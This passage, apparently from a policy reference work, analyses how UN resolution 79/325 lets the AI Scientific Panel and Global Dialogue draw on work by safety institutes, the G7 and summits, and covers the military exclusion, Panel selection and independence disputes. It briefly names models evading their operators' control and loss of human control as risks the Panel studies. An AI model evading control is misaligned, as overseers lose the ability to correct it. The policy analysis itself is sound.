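The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Consensus in the UN means that no state insisted on a vote, and several governments used the meeting to state their objections. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future. The EU's representative called the process "tougher than expected" and said its members were not entirely satisfied. The EU was pleased to join the consensus, but warned that its flexibility should not be mistaken for a willingness to compromise on its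 priorities, above all helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. It also repeated that it wanted a clear outcome from the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework.

China's position is on record in the joint statements of the bloc, which speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The statements therefore commit China to the intergovernmental plenary, the focus on development and the call for policy recommendations from the Dialogue. They don't show which of these China cared about most, or whether it would have accepted less than its partners.

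The United States, home to most of the leading frontier developers, had the most consequential reservations. It let the resolution pass, and its representative thanked the co-facilitators for steering the text to consensus, but then rejected efforts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". The representative also dissociated the United States from the references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. On the Dialogue, the US argued that states had no need to agree on common understandings, the one text they are supposed to agree under the resolution, and that doing so was inconsistent with "open and frank discussions". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the US also asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members in February 2026.

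## What the adopted resolution allows each body to take up

Resolution 79/325 is four pages long, with a preamble recalling earlier resolutions and twelve numbered paragraphs of decisions. It does not mention frontier AI, the summits, the G7 or the safety institutes. What the Panel and the Dialogue can do with work from these sources therefore depends on general phrases such as "existing research" and "governance approaches", which governments can read narrowly or broadly.

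### What counts as existing research

Under paragraph 1(a), the Panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It therefore can't run its own tests or surveys, but analysing research includes comparing studies, weighing them against each other and explaining why their results differ. The paragraph doesn't restrict who did the research, so the Panel can use a study by a safety institute or the OECD on the same terms as one by a university, as long as its own assessment meets the paragraph's standards of independence, rigour and inclusive participation.

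Codes of conduct and company policies are a harder case because they aren't research. The Panel's first report, published in July 2026, nevertheless cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind directly, as evidence that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A strict reading would let the Panel cite only studies of such documents, but no plenary of governments sets its rules, so in practice the Panel decides what it may cite.

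The Panel and UN staff also describe the mandate as including two functions that the co-facilitators had dropped. The Panel says its mandate covers the "state, risks and capabilities of AI", although the adopted paragraph doesn't mention capabilities. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel calls it an "early-warning system", a role dropped before the first draft resolution. The adopted wording would support a government that objected to either function.

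The restriction disadvantages countries outside the clubs more than members. According to the Panel, most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-language settings, and the Panel can't commission studies to correct that. A safety institute could run a test that Panel members had suggested informally and publish the results, which would then count as existing research. The resolution doesn't forbid this, but the Panel would have no money to pay the institute and no authority to require the test.

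### Informing governments without advising them

The Panel's annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United Nations University (2025), the UN's research arm, similarly advises scientific bodies to avoid prescriptive policymaking but keep their work directly applicable to decisions. These two aims are in tension. For example, the Panel reports that AI developers set their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. A regulator can act on this finding, but the Panel would have broken the rule if it had added that governments should set the thresholds. It could still describe what happened in a country where the government set them, or what researchers expect to happen if one did.

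A strict reader could take some statements in the report as recommendations. The Panel calls platforms for dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes one based at the UN as a "promising option". It also says that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary instruments, including developers' commitments.

Nobody can remove such sentences. The United Nations states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Under paragraph 1(d), governments can give their views to the Panel's Co-Chairs at meetings of the General Assembly, up to twice a year, but the Panel need not follow them. The Assembly has a stronger means of control because it can reconsider both mandates in the review of the Compact. Doing so over a paragraph on risk thresholds would be out of proportion, but the possibility gives the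 Panel a reason to be careful with governments whose support it will need.

The Panel words the rule slightly differently, calling itself "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". That would leave it free to give technical advice, for example on how a laboratory should test a model. The adopted wording doesn't limit the rule to policy in this way. The difference matters most for the safety institutes' guidance on testing. The Panel can report that one method produces more consistent results than another. It is unclear whether it can advise laboratories to use the better one, but in most cases it won't need to, because a laboratory can draw that conclusion from the finding.

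Paragraph 1 does not give the Panel the job of defining evaluation protocols or recommending benchmarks for responsible development and deployment, though Camelli and de Mooij describe it as doing both. The common framework they propose for testing frontier models would need either a new decision by states or another body to write it, with the Panel supplying the evidence.

### Briefs and outside experts

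Paragraph 1(a) provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read literally, this makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the Panel treats them as additional publications that it can issue whenever a subject is pressing, and UN staff describe them the same way. Issuing briefs separately gives the Panel its best chance of keeping up with frontier AI, since the next annual report isn't due until the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel chooses the subjects, and one brief it is considering would cover AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments would fit most naturally in that brief.

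The briefs are quicker to produce than the annual report, but Oweke, the former Group of 77 negotiator, writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that they are subject to less scientific scrutiny. A company or government that disliked a brief's conclusions could attack how the Panel reached them.

Under paragraph 1(c), the Panel can set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts". It could therefore, without asking governments first, create the group on capabilities and risks that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had proposed in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*. Oxford proposed four groups of 15 to 20 technical experts each, or 60 to 80 people in total, which is more than the Panel has members. Paragraph 1(c) doesn't state whether outsiders may join a working group, and its wording suggests that the Panel would consult them without making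 them members.

The safety institutes, METR and the OECD can contribute to the Panel's work through consultation. Staff at an institute could explain how they tested a model, which settings they used and why their result differs from a company's. But these bodies have no seat on the Panel and no right to a hearing. The Panel can ask for their data but has no right to it. The conflict-of-interest rules in paragraph 2 apply only to members and candidates, so the resolution doesn't require an adviser from a frontier developer to disclose anything.

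Panel members have to disclose conflicts of interest, but paragraph 2 doesn't require them to step aside. Yoshua Bengio, whom the UK government commissioned to chair the International AI Safety Report, is also one of the Panel's two Co-Chairs. The resolution allows him to hold both positions and leaves the Panel to decide how he should take part when it discusses the Safety Report.

### Whether the Dialogue's purpose narrows its safety theme

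Paragraph 4 makes the Dialogue a platform to discuss international cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue is also meant to facilitate discussions on AI governance aimed at using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides between and within countries. Three of the paragraph's seven themes suit the work of the summits, the G7 and the safety institutes: safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems (4(a)), the interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches (4(d)), and transparency, accountability and human oversight (4(f)).

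A government that wants to keep frontier risks off the agenda can argue that the purpose applies to every theme. On that reading, "safe" AI means AI that is safe to use for development, such as a medical chatbot that gives correct answers in Tigrinya. A session on whether a model could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside the purpose unless a speaker tied it to development. The paragraph's order supports this reading, since the purpose comes before the list of themes and nothing in the list exempts a theme from it.

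The same sentence also supports the opposite argument. States listed safety as a separate theme, ahead of capacity-building, which would be redundant if the theme could only restate the purpose. The word "including" before the list also indicates that the seven themes are examples. The development goals cover health, infrastructure and peaceful societies, so an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network or a power grid would directly set them back.

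The second argument is better, mainly because the link to development is easy to make. According to the Panel, developing countries are disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they have less capacity to limit the damage, and models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data. A minister from Kenya or Bangladesh could raise either point under theme 4(a) and then ask what developers had promised at Seoul. UN officials took the same view before the first session, when they named safety among the subjects the Dialogue would cover, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

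The purpose clause still affects emphasis, since advocates of a session on risk thresholds may have to explain why it belongs at the meeting, while a session on digital divides needs no justification. The clause doesn't fully carry over into the common understandings, the only text that states are to agree on. Under paragraph 8, these concern "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", with no reference to the Sustainable Development Goals or the seven themes. A government that wanted frontier safety among the priorities could point to that difference.

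### Two days, two Co-Chairs and one agreed text

Time is the tightest limit on discussion. Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, which must include a high-level government segment, the Panel's presentation and the thematic discussions. Two six-hour days would give each of the 193 member states less than four minutes, even if no company or researcher spoke. A minister could praise the Hiroshima code in that time, but delegates couldn't work through its eleven actions and compare them with their own laws, so any serious work on such a text has to happen before or after the meeting.

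Paragraph 7 lets the two Co-Chairs choose the main topics without the consent of states. The President of the General Assembly appoints Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, so a pair interested in frontier AI could devote a whole session to safety frameworks, and the next pair could drop the subject. For the 2026 session, the Co-Chairs stayed close to the resolution's list. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that their themes included AI's social, economic and other implications and the divides between countries. Safe and trustworthy AI and human rights were also themes. The programme published in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN-led e-commerce initiative eTrade for all, included a 90-minute session on other AI governance initiatives, their lessons and how they complement one another, which left room to discuss the work of groups such as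 the G7.

The Co-Chairs also write the summary. Since states don't negotiate it, the Co-Chairs can record a point that several delegations disliked, or omit one that several supported. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes the first summary as covering the main discussions and "emerging areas of convergence". A Co-Chair's view that positions are converging is a political judgment and binds nobody, but paragraph 8 requires the consultations on common understandings to take the summaries of earlier Dialogues into account. A club output that appears in the 2026 summary is therefore part of the material for the agreed text. If the Co-Chairs left it out, a government or another contributor has to raise it again.

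The Panel's report has no such place in paragraph 8, which mentions the summaries and "contributions from other stakeholders" but not the Panel. Negotiators will still have heard the Panel present its findings and can quote them freely. But if the Panel finds that outsiders can't verify companies' thresholds, the resolution doesn't require states to address that finding when they draw up their priorities.

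Camelli and de Mooij call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format", which is accurate for the annual meeting. But they want the process to end in a negotiated roadmap with six annexes. One of these, a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, would build on the Hiroshima process and set out shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. States could agree to all this, but paragraph 8 authorises consultations on something much smaller, and a government that opposed the roadmap could insist on the paragraph as written.

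### Two readings of the silence on clubs

One argument for a narrow reading is that states wrote links to existing work into the resolution where they wanted them. They named the AI for Good summit and the UN's development forum as venues, and the Inter-Agency Working Group as a source of staff support. In theme 4(b) they called for the use of "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms", but only for capacity-building. A lawyer could infer that states didn't intend similar links elsewhere. The drafting history supports this, since the co-facilitators had dropped broader references to existing initiatives before the zero draft. On this view, texts from the summits, the G7 and the safety institutes have no standing at the UN, and if the Panel or a Co-Chair relied heavily on them, they would be importing rules that most UN members had no part in writing.

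The broad reading relies on the purpose of the two bodies. The Panel summarises existing research, so it has to use research on frontier models that often comes from the clubs. The Dialogue is meant for sharing best practices, and Theme 4(d) would make little sense if the only "governance approaches" that participants could discuss were the UN's own. The preamble also recalls the Compact, and the resolution doesn't withdraw the Compact's instruction that the Panel draw on existing initiatives.

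The people who run the two bodies have adopted the broad reading. The United Nations says in its FAQ that the Panel won't replace or duplicate national and regional work. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Digital Watch that the Dialogue is a "dialogue of dialogues". The Panel's report names the summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the OECD and the network of safety institutes as places where developers, governments and scientists already meet, though it describes each of them as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, a 2025 policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, lists the OECD's AI observatory and UNESCO's method for assessing countries' readiness for AI as possible sources for the Panel.

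The broad reading is right about what the two bodies may do, but the narrow one is closer to the truth about what anyone can require of them. The Panel may cite the safety institutes, but it doesn't have to explain itself if it ignores them. Co-Chairs may invite the OECD to present its reporting framework, or invite a regional development bank instead. The OECD and the network attend as "relevant stakeholders", with no stronger claim to speak than a university. The UN bodies will therefore take up the clubs' work only where people choose to use it, and states that resent the clubs can oppose its use case by case without having to argue that it is forbidden.

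Because the resolution does not use the word "frontier", states that wanted to agree on a rule for frontier developers would have to say which developers they meant. They could borrow the Bletchley definition, which has no numerical threshold, or negotiate a new one in the limited time they have. Discussing the most capable models does not require a legal definition, and the Panel uses the term freely.

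### The military limit and dual-use risks

The resolution's firmest restriction, the limit to non-military AI, appears in the preamble and is not repeated in any of the twelve numbered paragraphs. The Panel and UN officials already treat it as binding, so objecting that a preamble only gives background would achieve nothing.

The scope of the limit is less clear. If it applied to every dual-use system, as Global Partners Digital had feared, little frontier AI would remain in scope. If it applied only to weapons, the Panel could study how armed forces use chatbots for planning.

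The Panel has taken a position between the two. It leaves out military applications and autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies "to the extent that they concern military domain". But it includes misuse of the same technologies by non-state actors, which it lists among the areas where evidence is too thin for firm conclusions. Whether the Panel covers a biological weapon therefore depends mostly on who would use it. It reports that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

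Cyberattacks are harder to sort into military and non-military. The Panel notes that attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in software. In one benchmark, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in a year. The Panel can report what a model can do without deciding whether the user will be a bank's security team, a criminal gang or a military cyber command, and it did so in a section on threats to critical infrastructure. It can't go on to examine how armed forces would use the ability against each other.

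The table applies the preamble and the Panel's interpretation to six hypothetical cases. The judgments are this reference's own.

| Case | Within the mandates? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang uses a commercial model to break into a hospital's computers | Yes | Neither the user nor the purpose is military |
| A lone attacker asks a chatbot for help in making a pathogen | Yes | The Panel treats misuse by non-state actors as a subject for research |
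| A safety institute measures how well a model finds software flaws | Yes | The test measures an ability, whoever may later use it |
| A civilian intelligence agency uses a model to enter another country's power grid | Disputed | The agency isn't military, but the operation could serve military aims |
| A government uses AI in a secret biological weapons programme | No | The weapon belongs to the military domain |
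| An army adapts an open model to choose targets | No | The purpose is military, although a civilian company built the model |

The Panel can also study models that evade their operators' control, a danger it discusses at length, provided the case doesn't involve military use. Most of the risks that the Bletchley signatories identified are therefore within the mandates. However, the military exclusion limits coverage of the most severe cases. States have more money, laboratories and trained staff than a lone attacker, so an assessment of biological risk that omits state weapons programmes may leave out the actors most able to do harm. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) treats the route from civilian technology to international conflict as one subject, but the Panel can study only the non-military part of it.

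Other bodies cover some of what remains. The General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024, and the Secretary-General has since reported on governments' views. A later United Nations document on the subject refers to "the military and other security domains", which could include policing and border control. The Panel and the Dialogue can also take up those two areas because they aren't military. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, has a working group on AI that reported in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). No comparable organisation oversees the ban on biological weapons.

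The limit is harder to enforce in the Dialogue, where a minister with two minutes to speak can mention autonomous weapons before anyone objects. But if the subject appeared in the Co-Chairs' summary or a draft of the common understandings, any government could object, including Russia, which insisted on a strict reading when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Governments could also raise the same objection to a paragraph on AI-assisted cyberattacks, though with less justification.

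### Four club outputs under the resolution

The resolution sets the same formal limits for every club output. The Panel can take an output to level 1 at most on the five-level scale, citation as evidence, because it has no power to agree on anything for states. The Dialogue's annual meeting can reach level 3, a mention in the Co-Chairs' summary, and the consultations under paragraph 8 can reach level 4, wording that states agree. Only the General Assembly can reach level 5. It could endorse a club's text in a separate resolution whether or not the Panel or the Dialogue had discussed it. Outputs differ in which clause allows them to be taken up and in how much of their content can be used.

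The International AI Safety Report is the easiest for the Panel to take up, because using its findings fits both the "existing research" and "non-prescriptive" terms of the resolution. The Panel has already cited the 2026 edition. At the Dialogue, the Safety Report has to compete with the Panel's own report, which is guaranteed a presentation under paragraph 5. States could name the Safety Report as a source of evidence in the common understandings, but governments that had just created a scientific panel would have little reason to give equal status to a report that the UK commissioned.

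The Panel can describe the Hiroshima code, cite published analysis of the companies' reports, and state how many organisations have reported. If Panel members scored each submission against the code's eleven actions, a strict reader would call that original research. The reporting data are also weak evidence under the standard of scientific credibility because they are unverified. The code fits theme 4(d) of the Dialogue because it is a governance approach, and delegates can ask how it compares with the EU's law or China's rules. States could then agree that developers everywhere should report on their practices in a common format, and might well do so without naming the G7.

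The Panel can report which companies have published thresholds under the Seoul commitments, how precise these are and whether outsiders can check them. Because its reports must be non-prescriptive, it can't tell companies where to set a threshold or governments to enforce one. Participants at the Dialogue can call for both under themes 4(a) and 4(f). In the consultations, states could write their own version of the commitments, for instance that a developer should stop work on a model whose severe risks it can't reduce. Companies can only contribute to the consultations, so such a text would record what governments expect of developers, not a new promise by the companies.

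Suppose safety institutes in three countries jointly test how well a new model finds flaws in the software that runs power stations. If they publish the results, the Panel can cite them as existing research. If they don't, Panel members can ask about the test under paragraph 1(c), but they can hardly base a finding on figures that readers can't check. Under the preamble, the test can serve as a measure of ability and as a warning about crime or accidents, but not as a study of wartime sabotage. At the Dialogue, theme 4(a) covers the results and theme 4(b) covers requests for training in the method. States could agree on shared testing methods as a priority area. Including one model's score in the agreed text would be of little use, because developers would probably have replaced the model before the review of the Compact was over.

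| Club output | Panel: highest level | Clause that decides it | Dialogue, with the consultations: highest level | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 1 | 1(a): it is "existing research" | 4 | 8: states may name it as a source, though only the Panel's report has a guaranteed presentation |
| Hiroshima code and reporting data | 1 | 1(a): published analysis counts as "existing research"; a new compliance study by the Panel probably doesn't | 4 | 8, with theme 4(d) on governance approaches |
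| Seoul commitments on risk thresholds | 1 | 1(a): "non-prescriptive" allows findings on thresholds but no advice on where to set them | 4 | 8, with themes 4(a) and 4(f); companies contribute but don't agree |
| Joint test by safety institutes | 1 | 1(a) for published results, within the preamble's non-military limit | 4 | 8, with themes 4(a) and 4(b), within the same limit |

Every 4 in the table depends on paragraph 8, which provides for only one round of consultations, under the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. The resolution doesn't provide for another round after the third or fourth Dialogue. If states fail to agree, or agree only on development and access to technology, the most that any of the four outputs can get from the Dialogue is a mention in the Co-Chairs' summary, unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

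Paragraph 9 offers a slower route that does not require agreement on any smaller group's text. It encourages UN agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity, including through research and tailored assistance. If the Panel reported that the safety institutes' methods produced reliable results, an agency could use those methods to train a country's regulators the following year.

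## The launch and the choice of Panel members, September 2025 to March 2026

The General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a three-hour informal meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, one month after adopting resolution 79/325. The launch fell during the Assembly's annual high-level week, when presidents and ministers set out very different views of how much say the UN should have over AI.

In their concept note, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), the organisers argued for the Dialogue by citing the 118 countries absent from prominent AI initiatives. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, promised every country "a seat at the table of AI". He said the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations,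 and would give efforts to coordinate AI governance a "stable home".

China wanted the UN to do more than complement other efforts. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and said the field could not become the preserve of wealthy nations. He wanted countries to align their rules and technical standards and gradually build a global framework, which is far more than a yearly two-day discussion. Latvia's foreign minister, speaking for the European Union (2025), called the UN "an appropriate forum", which leaves room for other forums. She stressed that the Panel should include people from law, ethics and the social sciences as well as AI experts.

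Speaking for the Group of 77, Iraq asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes", with priority for training, affordable finance and technology transfer. It also hoped for impartial "advice" from the Panel, although the resolution only lets the Panel inform governments. The next day the foreign ministers of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, called for AI governance under the UN with a real role for developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). None of these statements focused on the most capable models. Sierra Leone's foreign minister came closer in the Security Council on 24 September, when he called for a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold through AI.

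The United States stayed away from the launch, Caroli and Mande report in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. But Microsoft's president spoke there about investment in poorer countries' infrastructure, and Meta encouraged other governments to follow the White House's AI Action Plan.

### The American position

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had told the Security Council meeting that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. Two years earlier, at Bletchley, the United States had accepted that frontier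 models could cause catastrophic harm. In the same Security Council debate, Yoshua Bengio warned of bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and urged governments to exercise substantial oversight.

American objections extend to some of the clubs' work. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct", as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That criticism could easily apply to the G7's Hiroshima code, which the United States helped write. Kratsios (2026) also argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local".

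By June 2026 the US tone had softened slightly. Nextgov reported that a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". The United States also stayed in the network of safety institutes after the network changed its name in December 2025. This suggests that Washington would accept shared test methods at the UN more easily than a common rule on risk thresholds. But it has not offered to accept such methods there, and it would still object to UN authority.

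### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Guterres opened the search for Panel members at the launch meeting. The selection then had four steps:

1. Anyone could apply, or nominate someone else, until 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered an unpaid three-year term, in a personal capacity, to experts in AI and related fields. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.
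2. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.
3. Guterres announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026, as reported in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.
4. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February, for a term that ends on 11 February 2029.

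Guterres had to weigh expertise against the balance of regions, genders and disciplines, and give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. He chose 19 women and 21 men. The three reviewing organisations helped choose the members, although governments had deleted their names from the resolution's clause on the secretariat. According to the United Nations, they also staff the secretariat, which gives "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. This goes beyond the logistical role that Oweke says governments had wanted.

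The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have two nationals each, and 34 other countries have one. Judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Princeton and ETH Zürich have two members each, and no company has more than one employee on the Panel.

Under these limits, members' nationalities are spread more widely than their workplaces. Eight members hold posts at American universities, but only two of them are on the Panel as US nationals. The others include a Senegalese scientist at Princeton, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a computer scientist from Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. They may well know the needs of their home countries, but a government that hoped the Panel would build up research institutions in Africa or the Caribbean gains less from their seats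 than the list of nationalities suggests.

### The vote on 12 February

The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The official record of the meeting is document A/80/PV.72, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches.

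The US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Yet her government had let the resolution pass in August 2025, and the text had not changed since.

Ukraine objected to one candidate, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, because it saw a potential conflict of interest in his links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could register its objection only by abstaining on all 40 candidates. In June 2025, negotiators had removed the word "closed" from their description of the list, but in practice governments treated it as closed.

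Supporters also disagreed about what the Panel was for. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the EU and other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, called on members to uphold scientific excellence and independence. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted the vote. The UK asked members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then publish those procedures.

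The US vote doesn't restrict which sources the Panel can use. The US position will matter more in 2027, when states try to agree on common understandings.

### The first meeting and the Panel's own rules

The members first met on 3 March 2026, mostly online, and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as Co-Chairs. Guterres told them that the world was looking to them for clarity (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They first met in person in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host them.

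The AI Panel's Co-Chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both set and apply the Panel's rules, as Oweke explains in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. At the climate and biodiversity panels, governments set the rules and a smaller bureau applies them. The AI Panel also had to publish its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, with members spread around the world and mostly new to the UN.

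A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained that the Panel still hadn't explained how it decides what goes into a report when members disagree (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). The report presents a broad consensus, with a note that no member endorses every point, so readers can't tell how many members objected to a finding.

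The International AI Safety Report has a clearer rule for settling disagreements. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, the chair and secretariat seek consensus among the advisers whom governments nominate, and the chair decides if they can't reach it. The Panel could hardly adopt the same rule, since its members are equals and two of them share the chair, but it could publish a rule of its own.

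### How many members come from the clubs

Bengio is the most obvious link between the two reports. Another is Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whom India nominated to advise on the UK government's 2025 edition. The overlap is probably larger, since about 100 experts worked on that edition.

| Link to a club or company | Panel members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of, or adviser to, the International AI Safety Report | At least 2 | Bengio, Ravindran |
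| Main post at a US technology company | 4 | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
| Executive, founder or partner with a current role at another technology or consulting firm | 4 | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut) |
| Post at a safety institute | None in the published biographies | – |
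| Post at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI | None in the published biographies | – |

The four scientists in the second row are the ones Oweke counts. They sit on the Panel as nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, not the US. Microsoft, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments, but their employees on the Panel have quite different jobs. Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and Barral works on research and healthcare. Nickel's work is closest to the subject of the commitments, since he leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI.

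The lack of Panel members from the safety institutes is more surprising, given how much testing the institutes do. Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is perhaps the closest to such a member, since her biography mentions national and international AI safety work.

The Panel also has members from countries with no adviser on the Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Of the 37 countries with nationals on the Panel, 12 neither nominated an adviser nor belong to the EU. They include Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa, Russia and the United States.

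### What members can bring with them

Bengio and Ravindran have worked on the Safety Report, so they know the literature, which findings the advisers disputed and where the evidence was weak. That knowledge can save the Panel months of searching. They can also suggest methods, such as a way to compare two tests of the same model run with different settings.

People can bring a framing with them in the same way. If a report divides AI risk into misuse, malfunction and loss of control, its readers will look for those dangers first and may pay less attention to, say, how automated welfare decisions affect the people who depend on them. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. This doesn't prove that those members brought the framing with them, though it fits that explanation.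 The Panel's mandate covers risks, and forty people with no link to the Safety Report might have reached similar priorities in a year of rapid advances in AI.

Panel members can't consent on behalf of the governments or companies they have ties to. Ravindran once advised the Safety Report as India's nominee, but he sits on the Panel in a personal capacity, so his agreement to a sentence doesn't commit India to anything. Nickel can't make a promise for Meta either. Even if all 40 members praised the Seoul commitments, that would only reach level 1 on the five-level scale, citation as evidence. Members who work for companies also can't freely share their employers' confidential test results.

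### The dispute over independence

Oweke doubts that the Panel can protect its work from large technology firms when four members work mainly for such companies, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab, worry more about what the public can check than about who the members are. They say they have found no evidence of capture.

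Their evidence is mostly that information is missing. The Panel's report names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Dignum had served on the Secretary-General's advisory body that proposed the Panel in 2024, so at least one of the critics had wanted it to exist.

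The UN relies on disclosure to address this concern. It says members serve in a personal capacity and must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The Panel's breadth also offers some protection. Four of its 40 members are company scientists, each from a different, competing firm, and the other 36 can challenge a sentence that favours one of those firms.

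The Panel's breadth of membership protects the report as a whole better than it protects a single passage. If five members draft a paragraph on whether outsiders can verify companies' safety frameworks, and one of them works for a company with such a framework, other members may not know the subject well enough to notice wording that is too mild. The resolution doesn't require members to step aside from passages about their employers, but a rule that did so would address this problem with little difficulty. The rule could also cover Bengio when the Panel weighs the Safety Report against other evidence.

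Other bodies have gone further. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The European Union (2025) adopted rules under which experts on the scientific panel that supports its AI Act should be independent of any provider of AI systems. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, had similarly suggested a core committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. A ban of that kind would have excluded all four company scientists. The Panel would have lost their inside knowledge of how developers build and test models, which was the business groups' argument for including them.

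Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments might filter the Panel's reports. The Panel seems better protected from this than they suggest, because neither governments nor UN staff approve its text. Influence through donors or the secretariat is harder to rule out, so they want pooled funding and a clear separation between the scientists and the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy mandate.

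They list five reforms and say the Panel could make three of them itself: publish its method, document its deliberations, and set out disagreements openly. They leave the other two, on conflicts of interest and on funding and structure, to member states and the UN Secretariat. A standing committee on conflicts would take time to agree, but nothing in the resolution prevents the four company scientists, or Bengio, from publishing their own declarations of interest in the meantime.

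## What the Panel's first report of July 2026 drew from club-made science

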